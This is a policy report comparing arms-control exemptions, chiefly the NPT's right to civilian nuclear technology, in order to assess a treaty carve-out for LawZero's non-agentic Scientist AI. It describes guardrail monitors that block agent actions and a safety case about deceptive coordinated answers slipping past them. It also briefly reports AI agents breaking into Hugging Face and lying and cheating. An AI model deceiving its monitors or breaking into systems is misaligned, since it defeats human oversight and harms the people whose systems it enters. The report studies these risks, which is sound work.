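# Peaceful-use exemptions in arms control and what they imply for a scientific AI exemption

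## What a permitted-purpose clause is and what is proposed for AI

A permitted-purpose clause is a treaty provision that allows an otherwise banned or limited activity for a named purpose. It is also called an exemption or a carve-out. Most treaties that restrict a dangerous technology contain one, because the technology nearly always has other uses. Uranium enrichment produces fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Vaccine laboratories grow the same microbes that a weapons laboratory would. Many governments would refuse to sign a flat ban on any of these because they would lose a benefit they want to keep.

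The exception can also weaken the ban. A state that wants what is banned can do much of the work under the permitted heading, and outsiders may see the same buildings, equipment and staff either way. Even a state with no such plan gains latency, the ability to make the banned item quickly, from permitted activity. Drafters therefore need a clause wide enough to cover the use they mean to protect and narrow enough that the ban still has effect.

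AI now raises the same problem. Some researchers want governments to restrict agentic AI, which plans and acts over time to pursue goals, and to favour AI that only explains and predicts. Nobody has tried such a rule, so the older treaties are the closest thing to evidence of how it might work.

### Five forms of exemption

The simplest kind of permitted-purpose clause to write is a declared right. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, and its Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A state does not have to apply for permission to exercise this right, although another article requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of their nuclear material.

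A general purpose criterion prohibits a whole class of things except in types and quantities that permitted purposes justify. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for an allowed purpose, such as medicine, farming or protection against gas, and holds a type and an amount that fit that purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks could therefore hold a few grams of nerve agent, but an army depot could not hold forty tonnes. An important strength of the criterion is that it covers chemicals invented after the convention was signed. Its weakness is that legality depends on intent, which inspectors can only infer from what they find and how much of it there is.

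A quantity cap removes some of that guesswork. The same convention has a short list of the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, whatever the purpose.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the parties approve some exemptions case by case. A government that still needs a chemical after the phase-out date asks the other parties to approve a stated quantity for a stated use and period. This request is called a nomination. The best-known example is asthma inhalers that used chlorofluorocarbons.

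The self-judged permit is at the opposite extreme from the nomination, since a state can grant it to itself or its nationals without anyone else's approval. For example, the 1946 whaling convention lets each government license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many they may kill.

Treaties mix these forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, adds a cap to a general purpose criterion, so a party with two tonnes of sarin would break the cap even if all of it were for testing gas masks.

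### Five questions and three outcomes

Clauses as different as these become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

1. Who decides what is exempt? A whaling permit needs one government's signature. A nomination under the Montreal Protocol needs a decision of the parties together.
2. What do the rules measure? Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but they cannot weigh the purpose of an experiment.
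3. How much does the clause allow? The chemical convention has its one tonne, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no ceiling on how much uranium a state may enrich for peaceful use.
4. For how long? An approved nomination lapses after the period it names. The right to nuclear energy has no end date.
5. Who checks? The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for declared nuclear material and inspects it, a system that goes by the name of safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate at all.

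The answers affect what happens after a treaty is signed. An exemption has stayed narrow if its uses, amounts and users in practice are no broader than the drafters expected. It has widened if states do more under it than the drafters expected, whether through greater volume, new uses, or drift, which is a change in the accepted meaning of a treaty's words without an amendment to the text. It has served as cover if a state used the permitted purpose to hide or explain a programme that the treaty forbade.

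Widening may be lawful, and sometimes every party welcomes it, but cover is a breach by definition. A single exemption can have more than one outcome. For example, a clause for protective research might stay narrow in a hundred countries and shelter a weapons programme in one. Outsiders can see growth in a declared activity from the declarations, but they learn of cover only when an inspector, a defector or a spy exposes it. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of compliance if nobody was in a position to look.

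### Scientist AI

An AI exemption would most obviously protect Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build it. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

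LawZero proposes separating intelligence from agency. Its overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), breaks agency into three ingredients. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess engine's preference for winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. All three come in degrees, so a clause exempting "non-agentic AI" would be awkward to draft because it would need to set a threshold.

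Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part has goals of its own or acts in the world. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, a post from 2023, had already set out the arithmetic behind this. The machine should not pick the best theory and trust it. It should take the answer that each theory implies and weight it by how probable the theory is, given the data:

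P(answer | question, data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the evidence about a new drug is consistent with two theories. The drug damages the liver in 1% of patients under the first theory, which has probability 0.7, and in 20% under the second, which has probability 0.3. The probability-weighted risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 1%, and a doctor might act on that answer. No computer can calculate this sum over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate it.

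People wrote most of the training text to persuade, sell or please, so a network that learns to imitate it may pick up those aims along with the facts. LawZero's answer is to label the source of each claim before training, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". The labelled statement is true even though the claim is false, and the network has to work out whether the Earth is flat. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the resulting network to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

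Bengio and colleagues named three uses in 2025: helping human scientists with research, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping to build still more capable AI safely. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability were too high. This use assumes that agents are still running, so it fits a regime that limits agentic AI better than one that abolishes it.

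### What the 2026 safety case adds

The 2025 paper made its argument without equations. In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. The argument covers only one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability.

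Their central requirement is consequence invariance. Developers fix the dataset in advance and adjust the network only by how well it explains that dataset. They never reward the network, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened in the world after it gave an answer. This rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to bring about the results it is rewarded for. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it gets no training signal that favours one effect over another.

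The argument then runs as follows. Take a harm that no single wrong answer could cause, because it would require many false reassurances, all consistent with one another, to slip past the guardrail. Among all the Predictors that random starting conditions could yield, very few would happen to give such a coordinated set of answers. Training has no direct reason to seek those few out. Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound:

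P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, and C is the factor by which training might raise that share. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

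The inequality is easy to accept, but the argument depends on R and C being small. The paper supports this with structural arguments and has no measurements from a trained system. It also gives requirements for labelling sources but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in any human-readable statement, although they argue that exploiting such beliefs would still require the rare coordinated pattern. The guardrail is also limited to what can be learned from the data, so it could miss a hazard that leaves no trace there.

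The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The last gap is a practical concern because LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. An exemption based on the safety case would therefore have to cover only the Predictor. It would also have to require a review of the training record, because the property that is supposed to make the Predictor safe lies in how its developers trained it, and a sample of its answers would reveal little about that.

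### Who asks for what

Bengio proposed something close to an exemption in the 2023 post. He reasoned that if AI can deliver its benefits without acting in the world, this would suggest "banning powerful autonomous AI systems that can act in the world" unless someone proves them safe. He pointed to international agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples to learn from. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues asked policymakers to favour the non-agentic path, adding that countries may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get much of what they want from AI in a safer way.

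The nuclear bargain follows that logic. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft AI treaty, described access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation to the countries that went without nuclear weapons.

LawZero's researchers still want their own system to be regulated. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that governments or operators will have to restrict access to it, because people could misuse it and a user might turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. For a public version, they suggest allowing only factual questions, and none about how agents behave.

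Pressure for AI rules had grown by September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such incidents to the way companies train their models, and called for effective governance and a different training method. Later in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked that no company or country develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He also wanted licences for frontier AI like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, along with incident reports and compulsory liability insurance. He called for joint work on AI that is safe by design, "guaranteed by international agreements".

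Bengio did not mention Scientist AI or ask for an exemption in the speech. He described a licence that every frontier system would need, agentic or not. A Scientist AI would have to prove its safety to get one, much as a nomination has to be justified under the Montreal Protocol, and would have no standing right to exist. The idea of a scientific exemption comes from reading the speech together with his earlier writing.

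No published draft treaty appears to name Scientist AI as an exception. The closest is probably Article IV of a draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That article would allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits agentic AI, and the frontier AI bills before the US Congress have not become law. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists his proposals, which include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models but no separate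 treatment for AI that does not act.

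## The right to civilian nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). That figure includes North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally disputed. Five parties count as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, is a large part of what the other parties received in return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons.

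### What Article IV contains

The first paragraph of Article IV leaves intact every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties hold this right "without discrimination" and must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II". In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Mark Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, points out that the wording acknowledges a right states already had as part of their sovereignty rather than creating one.

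Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from helping any other state to obtain a nuclear weapon, and Article II bars the other parties from making one, receiving one or seeking help in making one. Article III requires these other parties to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV does not mention Article III, but the parties named all three articles as conditions of the Article IV right to civilian nuclear technology at their review conference in 2000. Goodman reads Article IV as not protecting a nuclear programme that a state runs in secret.

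In the second paragraph of Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and those able to help others should do so, with particular regard to developing countries. Some of this has happened. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, a rise about 50% larger than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. Much of the use of nuclear technology is unrelated to electricity. For example, hospitals treat cancer with radiation, and pest controllers release insects sterilized by radiation.

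However, the duty to share is weaker than it looks. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology and obliged others to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States also made clear that it would keep its export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, controls the most sensitive equipment more strictly than the treaty requires. Developing countries often complain that such controls infringe their rights, but Goodman sees little empirical evidence for this.

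### Whether the right covers making fuel

The sharpest dispute concerns enrichment and reprocessing, two steps in the nuclear fuel cycle that the treaty does not mention. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either step can produce material for a reactor or a bomb.

In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's Foreign Ministry asserted a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and asked the treaty's parties to declare that proliferation concerns may not restrict this right in any way. Many non-aligned states take a milder position. In a working paper quoted in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'* (Pandey, 2026), they claim that each party has a sovereign right to set its own fuel-cycle policy, in line with its rights and obligations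 under the treaty.

There is a good legal case for the milder version. If Article IV acknowledges an existing freedom, a peaceful activity is lawful unless another article forbids it, and no article forbids enrichment. The negotiating history supports this reading. American diplomats told other governments in the 1960s that they could enrich uranium and stockpile it under inspection, and the Johnson administration repeated this to the US Senate in 1968. These statements carry unusual weight because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together. Later practice also supports the reading, since Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all built enrichment plants without being accused of a breach for that alone. Sokolski's *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), a collection of essays by critics of this reading, concedes that most foreign ministries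 accept it, including the US State Department.

Iran also has a practical argument. It bought into Eurodif, a European enrichment company, in the 1970s and never received the uranium it expected, so it has some reason to doubt that foreign suppliers will always deliver.

Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, made the American case for stricter limits at the treaty's 2005 review conference. In *NPT Article IV* (Ford 2005), he argued that a state in breach of the treaty cannot invoke Article IV to avoid sanctions, and that no state has a right to receive any particular technology from another. He acknowledged that the treaty does not settle whether a compliant state may develop the full fuel cycle. But he listed signs that should make others suspect a weapons programme, including nuclear activity with "little coherence for peaceful purposes but great coherence for weapons purposes".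 An example would be a country that builds an enrichment plant but has no reactor that needs its product. Ford treated the lack of civilian need as evidence of a breach of Article II, but did not argue that it automatically puts such a plant outside Article IV.

Robert Zarate went further in a chapter of Sokolski's book, arguing that suppliers could withhold a dangerous technology as long as they delivered its benefits in another way, because the treaty's preamble refers to making the benefits of nuclear technology available to all parties. For instance, they could sell a country reactor fuel but not the plant that makes it. He added that Articles I and II rule out peaceful activity that helps a state acquire weapons, and that Article III requires that inspectors be able to check peaceful activity effectively. On this view, the right covers fuel-making only where it brings an economic benefit,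 carries a low risk of proliferation and can be inspected effectively.

This would be a sensible rule for a new treaty, but it is a strained reading of the existing one. Zarate quotes a Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, who told the negotiators in 1966 that a ban on the final act of manufacture might come too late. A Burmese delegate answered that the ban should start at the production of fissile material. These speeches show that negotiators understood the danger and discussed a ban on fuel-making, but the treaty they finished two years later does not contain one. The better conclusion is that a compliant state may make fuel under inspection, that nobody has to sell it the equipment, and that it loses the benefit of the doubt if it hides things.

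The treaty leaves the choice of civilian nuclear technology to each government. President George W. Bush tried to change this by agreement in 2004, offering reliable fuel supplies to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Argentina, Jordan and Iran were among the countries unwilling to give up that option. Most of these governments had no known plan for a bomb but did not want to surrender a right that others would keep.

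### What inspectors check, and what they missed in Iraq

A party without nuclear weapons has to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still lack one. The government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and each plant keeps accounts of its material. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. They also install cameras and seals to tell whether anyone moved material between visits.

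The central calculation resembles a shop's stocktake:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measured stocks of nuclear material rarely match the records exactly, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes. The IAEA therefore aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). This is easy at a small reactor, where inspectors count fuel rods, but much harder at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals help, but this arithmetic gives some basis to Sokolski's complaint that the agency loses track of many bombs' worth of material each year at declared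 fuel-making plants.

The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components within about ten days. Inspectors who did their job correctly but discovered a theft after a month would be too late to prevent this.

The system had a more basic weakness before 1991 because it concentrated on material that governments had declared, and Iraq exploited this. Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they checked the fuel and reported nothing missing. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in buildings that the inspectors did not visit, some of them at Tuwaitha. Iraq was also building large plants elsewhere to separate uranium isotopes with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War, and it had a secret centrifuge programme and a site for weapon design.

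The civilian programme gave Iraq trained scientists, laboratories and a respectable reason to deal with foreign suppliers. France and the Soviet Union provided highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered a crash effort to extract bomb material from this fuel between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors uncovered most of the weapons programme only after Iraq's defeat, when they had special powers from the UN Security Council.

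Iraq's peaceful programme provided cover for its weapons work in two ways. It gave Iraq an explanation for having a nuclear establishment, and clean inspection reports made that establishment look harmless. Most of the enrichment work involved no inspected material, so better accounting at Tuwaitha would have done little to expose it.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA expanded its inspection powers through the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting. They may also take dust swabs, in which a few particles of enriched uranium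 can reveal undeclared work even after workers have cleaned the room.

Inspectors had previously checked whether a state's declared stock of nuclear material was intact. Under the Additional Protocol, they could also check whether the declaration was complete. This is much harder to establish, and even the protocol does not let inspectors go wherever they like. They still need a lead from satellite images, trade records or a government's intelligence service.

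The protocol is also voluntary. The James Martin Center counts 144 states with a protocol in force and 12 that have signed but not ratified one. A government that plans to cheat has a reason to stay out or leave. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol without ratifying it until 2006. It resumed in 2016 as part of a nuclear deal and stopped again in 2021.

### How close lawful enrichment comes to a bomb

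Even perfect inspection would leave the problem of latency. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel at 3% to 5%, and weapon-grade uranium is about 90%. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapon grade is done by the time it reaches reactor level, even though its concentration is still far below 90%.

Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed at concentration x_F into P kilograms of product at x_P and leaves W kilograms of waste, or "tails", at x_W. Then:

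SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a batch becomes purer in either. With natural uranium as feed and tails of 0.3% throughout, the route to one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium looks like this:

| Enrichment level | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of total work |
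|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% | 24 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

By the time the uranium reaches 4% enrichment, the plant has removed 194 of the original 218 kilograms. The later steps take much less work because so little material remains.

Starting with enriched uranium shortens the warning time. A plant that needs one year to turn natural uranium into a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium would need about four months if it started with a sufficient stock enriched to 4%, about five weeks from 20%, and about nine days from 60%. These figures exclude the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon.

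Fuelling a power reactor also takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. A large reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 SWU to enrich. The same work could produce weapon-grade uranium for about 20 bombs. A quantity cap like the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit would therefore be of little use for enrichment capacity, because a cap high enough to supply one power station would be far too high for security. Limits on the level of enrichment and the size of the stock are more promising.

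### The exception for submarines

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. It allows submarine reactors, for example. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards while it uses it for a military purpose that the treaty allows.

The state first has to make an arrangement with the IAEA. It must tell the agency how much material is involved, confirm that it will not use the material in a weapon, and agree on the circumstances in which safeguards will stop. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civilian use. The arrangement does not require the agency to approve the military activity or the state to reveal classified details of the reactor. Since a submarine may serve for 30 years, its fuel could go without ordinary inspection for decades.

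No country had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021. Australia plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines, and British and American naval reactors run on weapon-grade uranium. The partners say that Australia will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Tampering with such a reactor would be difficult and conspicuous. China remains one of the plan's fiercest critics.

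The precedent Australia sets is a bigger concern than its intentions. Brazil is developing a naval reactor and has its own enrichment plant, so it would not depend on sealed reactor units from abroad. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors one day. A state with its own enrichment plant and plans for naval reactors could enrich uranium to a high level, call it submarine fuel and ask inspectors not to check it. The arrangement Australia negotiates will probably influence how much the IAEA can ask of such a state.

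### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. The Soviet Union had already supplied it with a research reactor and trained many of its scientists. North Korea had built a second reactor at Yongbyon on its own, using a design similar to that of Britain's first nuclear power stations. It called this a power reactor, but the reactor had an electrical capacity of only five megawatts and was well suited to making plutonium.

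Inspectors quickly caught North Korea's first lie, a declaration that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out when a sample was separated. The IAEA's laboratory found signs of several operations over several years. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

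North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the treaty after talks with the United States. A 1994 agreement froze its reactor, and inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the rods. It tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant.

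The peaceful label covered the reactor and gave the country time. North Korea hid its early plutonium separation and its enrichment effort, but inspectors knew where the 8,000 rods were until the day it told them to leave. Safeguards can give warning, but others have to respond. Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and does not require it to return what it gained as a member.

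### Iran before and after the attacks

Russia completed Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr and supplies its fuel, so the station is a weak justification for Iran's enrichment plants. Iran says, however, that it wants to fuel future reactors without depending on foreign suppliers.

Iran began its enrichment programme in secret, with centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. An Iranian opposition group revealed a plant under construction at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA confirmed undeclared nuclear activities the following year, and its board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. The United States concluded that Iran had meant to build weapons, and American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapon-design work in 2003. Another hidden enrichment plant, at Fordow, became public in 2009.

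A 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers added numerical limits that Article IV lacks. It limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kg, which would contain at most 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By 2025, according to figures that Pandey quotes, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and Iran's power station cannot use it. Pandey describes the enrichment as a protest and a bargaining tactic, but it also completed about 98% of the enrichment work needed to make weapons from this uranium.

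In this last phase, unlike the one before 2003, Iran made the material openly and inspectors measured it. The peaceful programme was providing latency, the capacity to build a weapon quickly, more than cover for secret weapons work. It still provided some cover, since the IAEA was still asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, and the agency's board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025.

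Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. But Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined the campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working and ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium. As late as November 2026, the agency did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

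Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after Oman's foreign minister had reported significant progress in talks between Washington and Tehran. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported further strikes on nuclear sites during that war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the two countries reached an initial deal in June, which called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire.

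By November the talks had stalled. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60% but refused to send it abroad, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The headline of the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the outlook had not improved by December.

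Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, and that the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich. But before June 2025 the agency could state the size of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram, and now it cannot say where the material is. If Iran kept the uranium and some centrifuges, the little work that remains would need only a small plant, which would be easier to hide than Natanz was. Pandey also warns that attacks may push a government towards the weapons they are supposed to prevent. Iranian media reported in March 2026 that a bill to leave the NPT was on a fast track.

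### The 2026 review conference

The parties met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, and that war overshadowed the meeting. The United States wanted the final document to single out Iran, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks on facilities that had been under international inspection. An earlier draft condemned the attacks, but the final draft left this out and instead stated in paragraph 15 that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

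Diplomats interviewed for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) said that Iran rejected that sentence and the American delegation insisted on it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward because he saw no consensus. He cited difficulties with more than one section but called the language on Iran a very important reason. To win over Russia, the drafters had apparently already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme.

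It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome, so the parties left the scope of Article IV unchanged. They met neither Iran's demand for an unrestricted right nor the American demand for limits on fuel-making. Goodman had predicted before the meeting that the parties could agree on this point only if the text quoted the treaty without elaboration. The next review conference is due in 2031.

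### The countries with reactors and no weapons

It would be a mistake to judge the exemption only by its famous cases, Iraq, North Korea and Iran, because in most countries the growth of nuclear power has not led to a bomb. Nuclear power has spread widely under the treaty, as its drafters hoped, from six countries in 1968 to the 31 that Goodman counts today. Seven of these have nuclear weapons: the five nuclear-weapon states, India and Pakistan. The other 24, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Iran, do not. Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no commercial nuclear power.

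The raw count cannot show whether civilian technology makes a country more likely to acquire a bomb, because countries also differ in wealth, enemies and allies. Political scientists have tried to separate these influences and reached different conclusions.

Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Using regression analysis, he found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme, after allowing for other causes such as military disputes. They were also more likely to obtain a bomb. The association was strongest for countries that faced security threats, but it appeared even for help that looks innocent, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a weapons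 programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that, from 1954 to 2000, countries running or building power reactors were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than countries that were not. Among the countries that did pursue weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors add technical skill, but argues that they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and give foreign suppliers leverage. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account, since both explored weapons in the 1970s and retreated under pressure from the United States, including over the nuclear supplies their power programmes relied on.

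The disagreement is partly due to differences in what each author counted. A cooperation agreement may cover research reactors, laboratories or training, and a country can have several such agreements without ever building a power station. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada. By contrast, a country that runs power reactors on imported fuel does not need to learn how to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Some governments may also have signed agreements because they already wanted a bomb, in which case Fuhrmann's results would overstate the effect of the help.

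The two titles are also less contradictory than they sound, because weapons programmes are so rare that a large relative increase can leave the absolute risk low. To use invented numbers, if a country has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year and foreign help triples it to 0.6%, the risk over 25 years rises from about 5% to about 14%. Critics could fairly call that help dangerous, and defenders could point out just as fairly that six out of seven recipients never tried to build a bomb.

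The most useful distinction for drafting an exemption is between operating reactors and making their fuel. Ford said in 2005 that more than 170 parties had decided they did not need enrichment or reprocessing. Some have since made that choice binding. The United Arab Emirates gave up both activities in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and it now runs four large power reactors. The agreement also lets it reopen the terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East a better deal.

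## Peaceful nuclear explosions, an exemption that was closed

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises countries without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits of nuclear explosions for civilian work, such as digging canals or freeing natural gas from rock. This technology is even closer to a weapon than an enrichment plant, which can supply fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. No country ever received any benefits under the article, and the last peaceful nuclear explosion took place in the Soviet Union in September 1988.

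### What engineers hoped for

A nuclear explosive fits down a drill hole and releases an enormous amount of energy. A shallow explosion blasts out a crater, and a row of them can cut a channel. A deeper explosion cracks the surrounding rock, which lets trapped gas or oil flow. An explosion in salt leaves a cavity that can store fuel.

The physicist Fred Reines concluded in 1950 that radioactivity would leave few practical uses for peaceful nuclear explosions. Hydrogen bombs revived the idea because, although they still need a small fission bomb as a trigger, much of their energy can come from cheap fuel that leaves almost no long-lived radioactive waste. This seemed likely to cut both cost and radioactivity about tenfold (Nordyke 1998, *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*).

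The US Atomic Energy Commission announced its Plowshare programme in June 1958. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests with 35 detonations between December 1961 and May 1973. Planners considered a harbour in Alaska, which they abandoned in 1962, and a new canal through Panama. *The Nuclear Testing Program* gives an estimate that the canal would have required about 250 explosions totalling 120 megatons, and an evacuation that continued for months after the digging.

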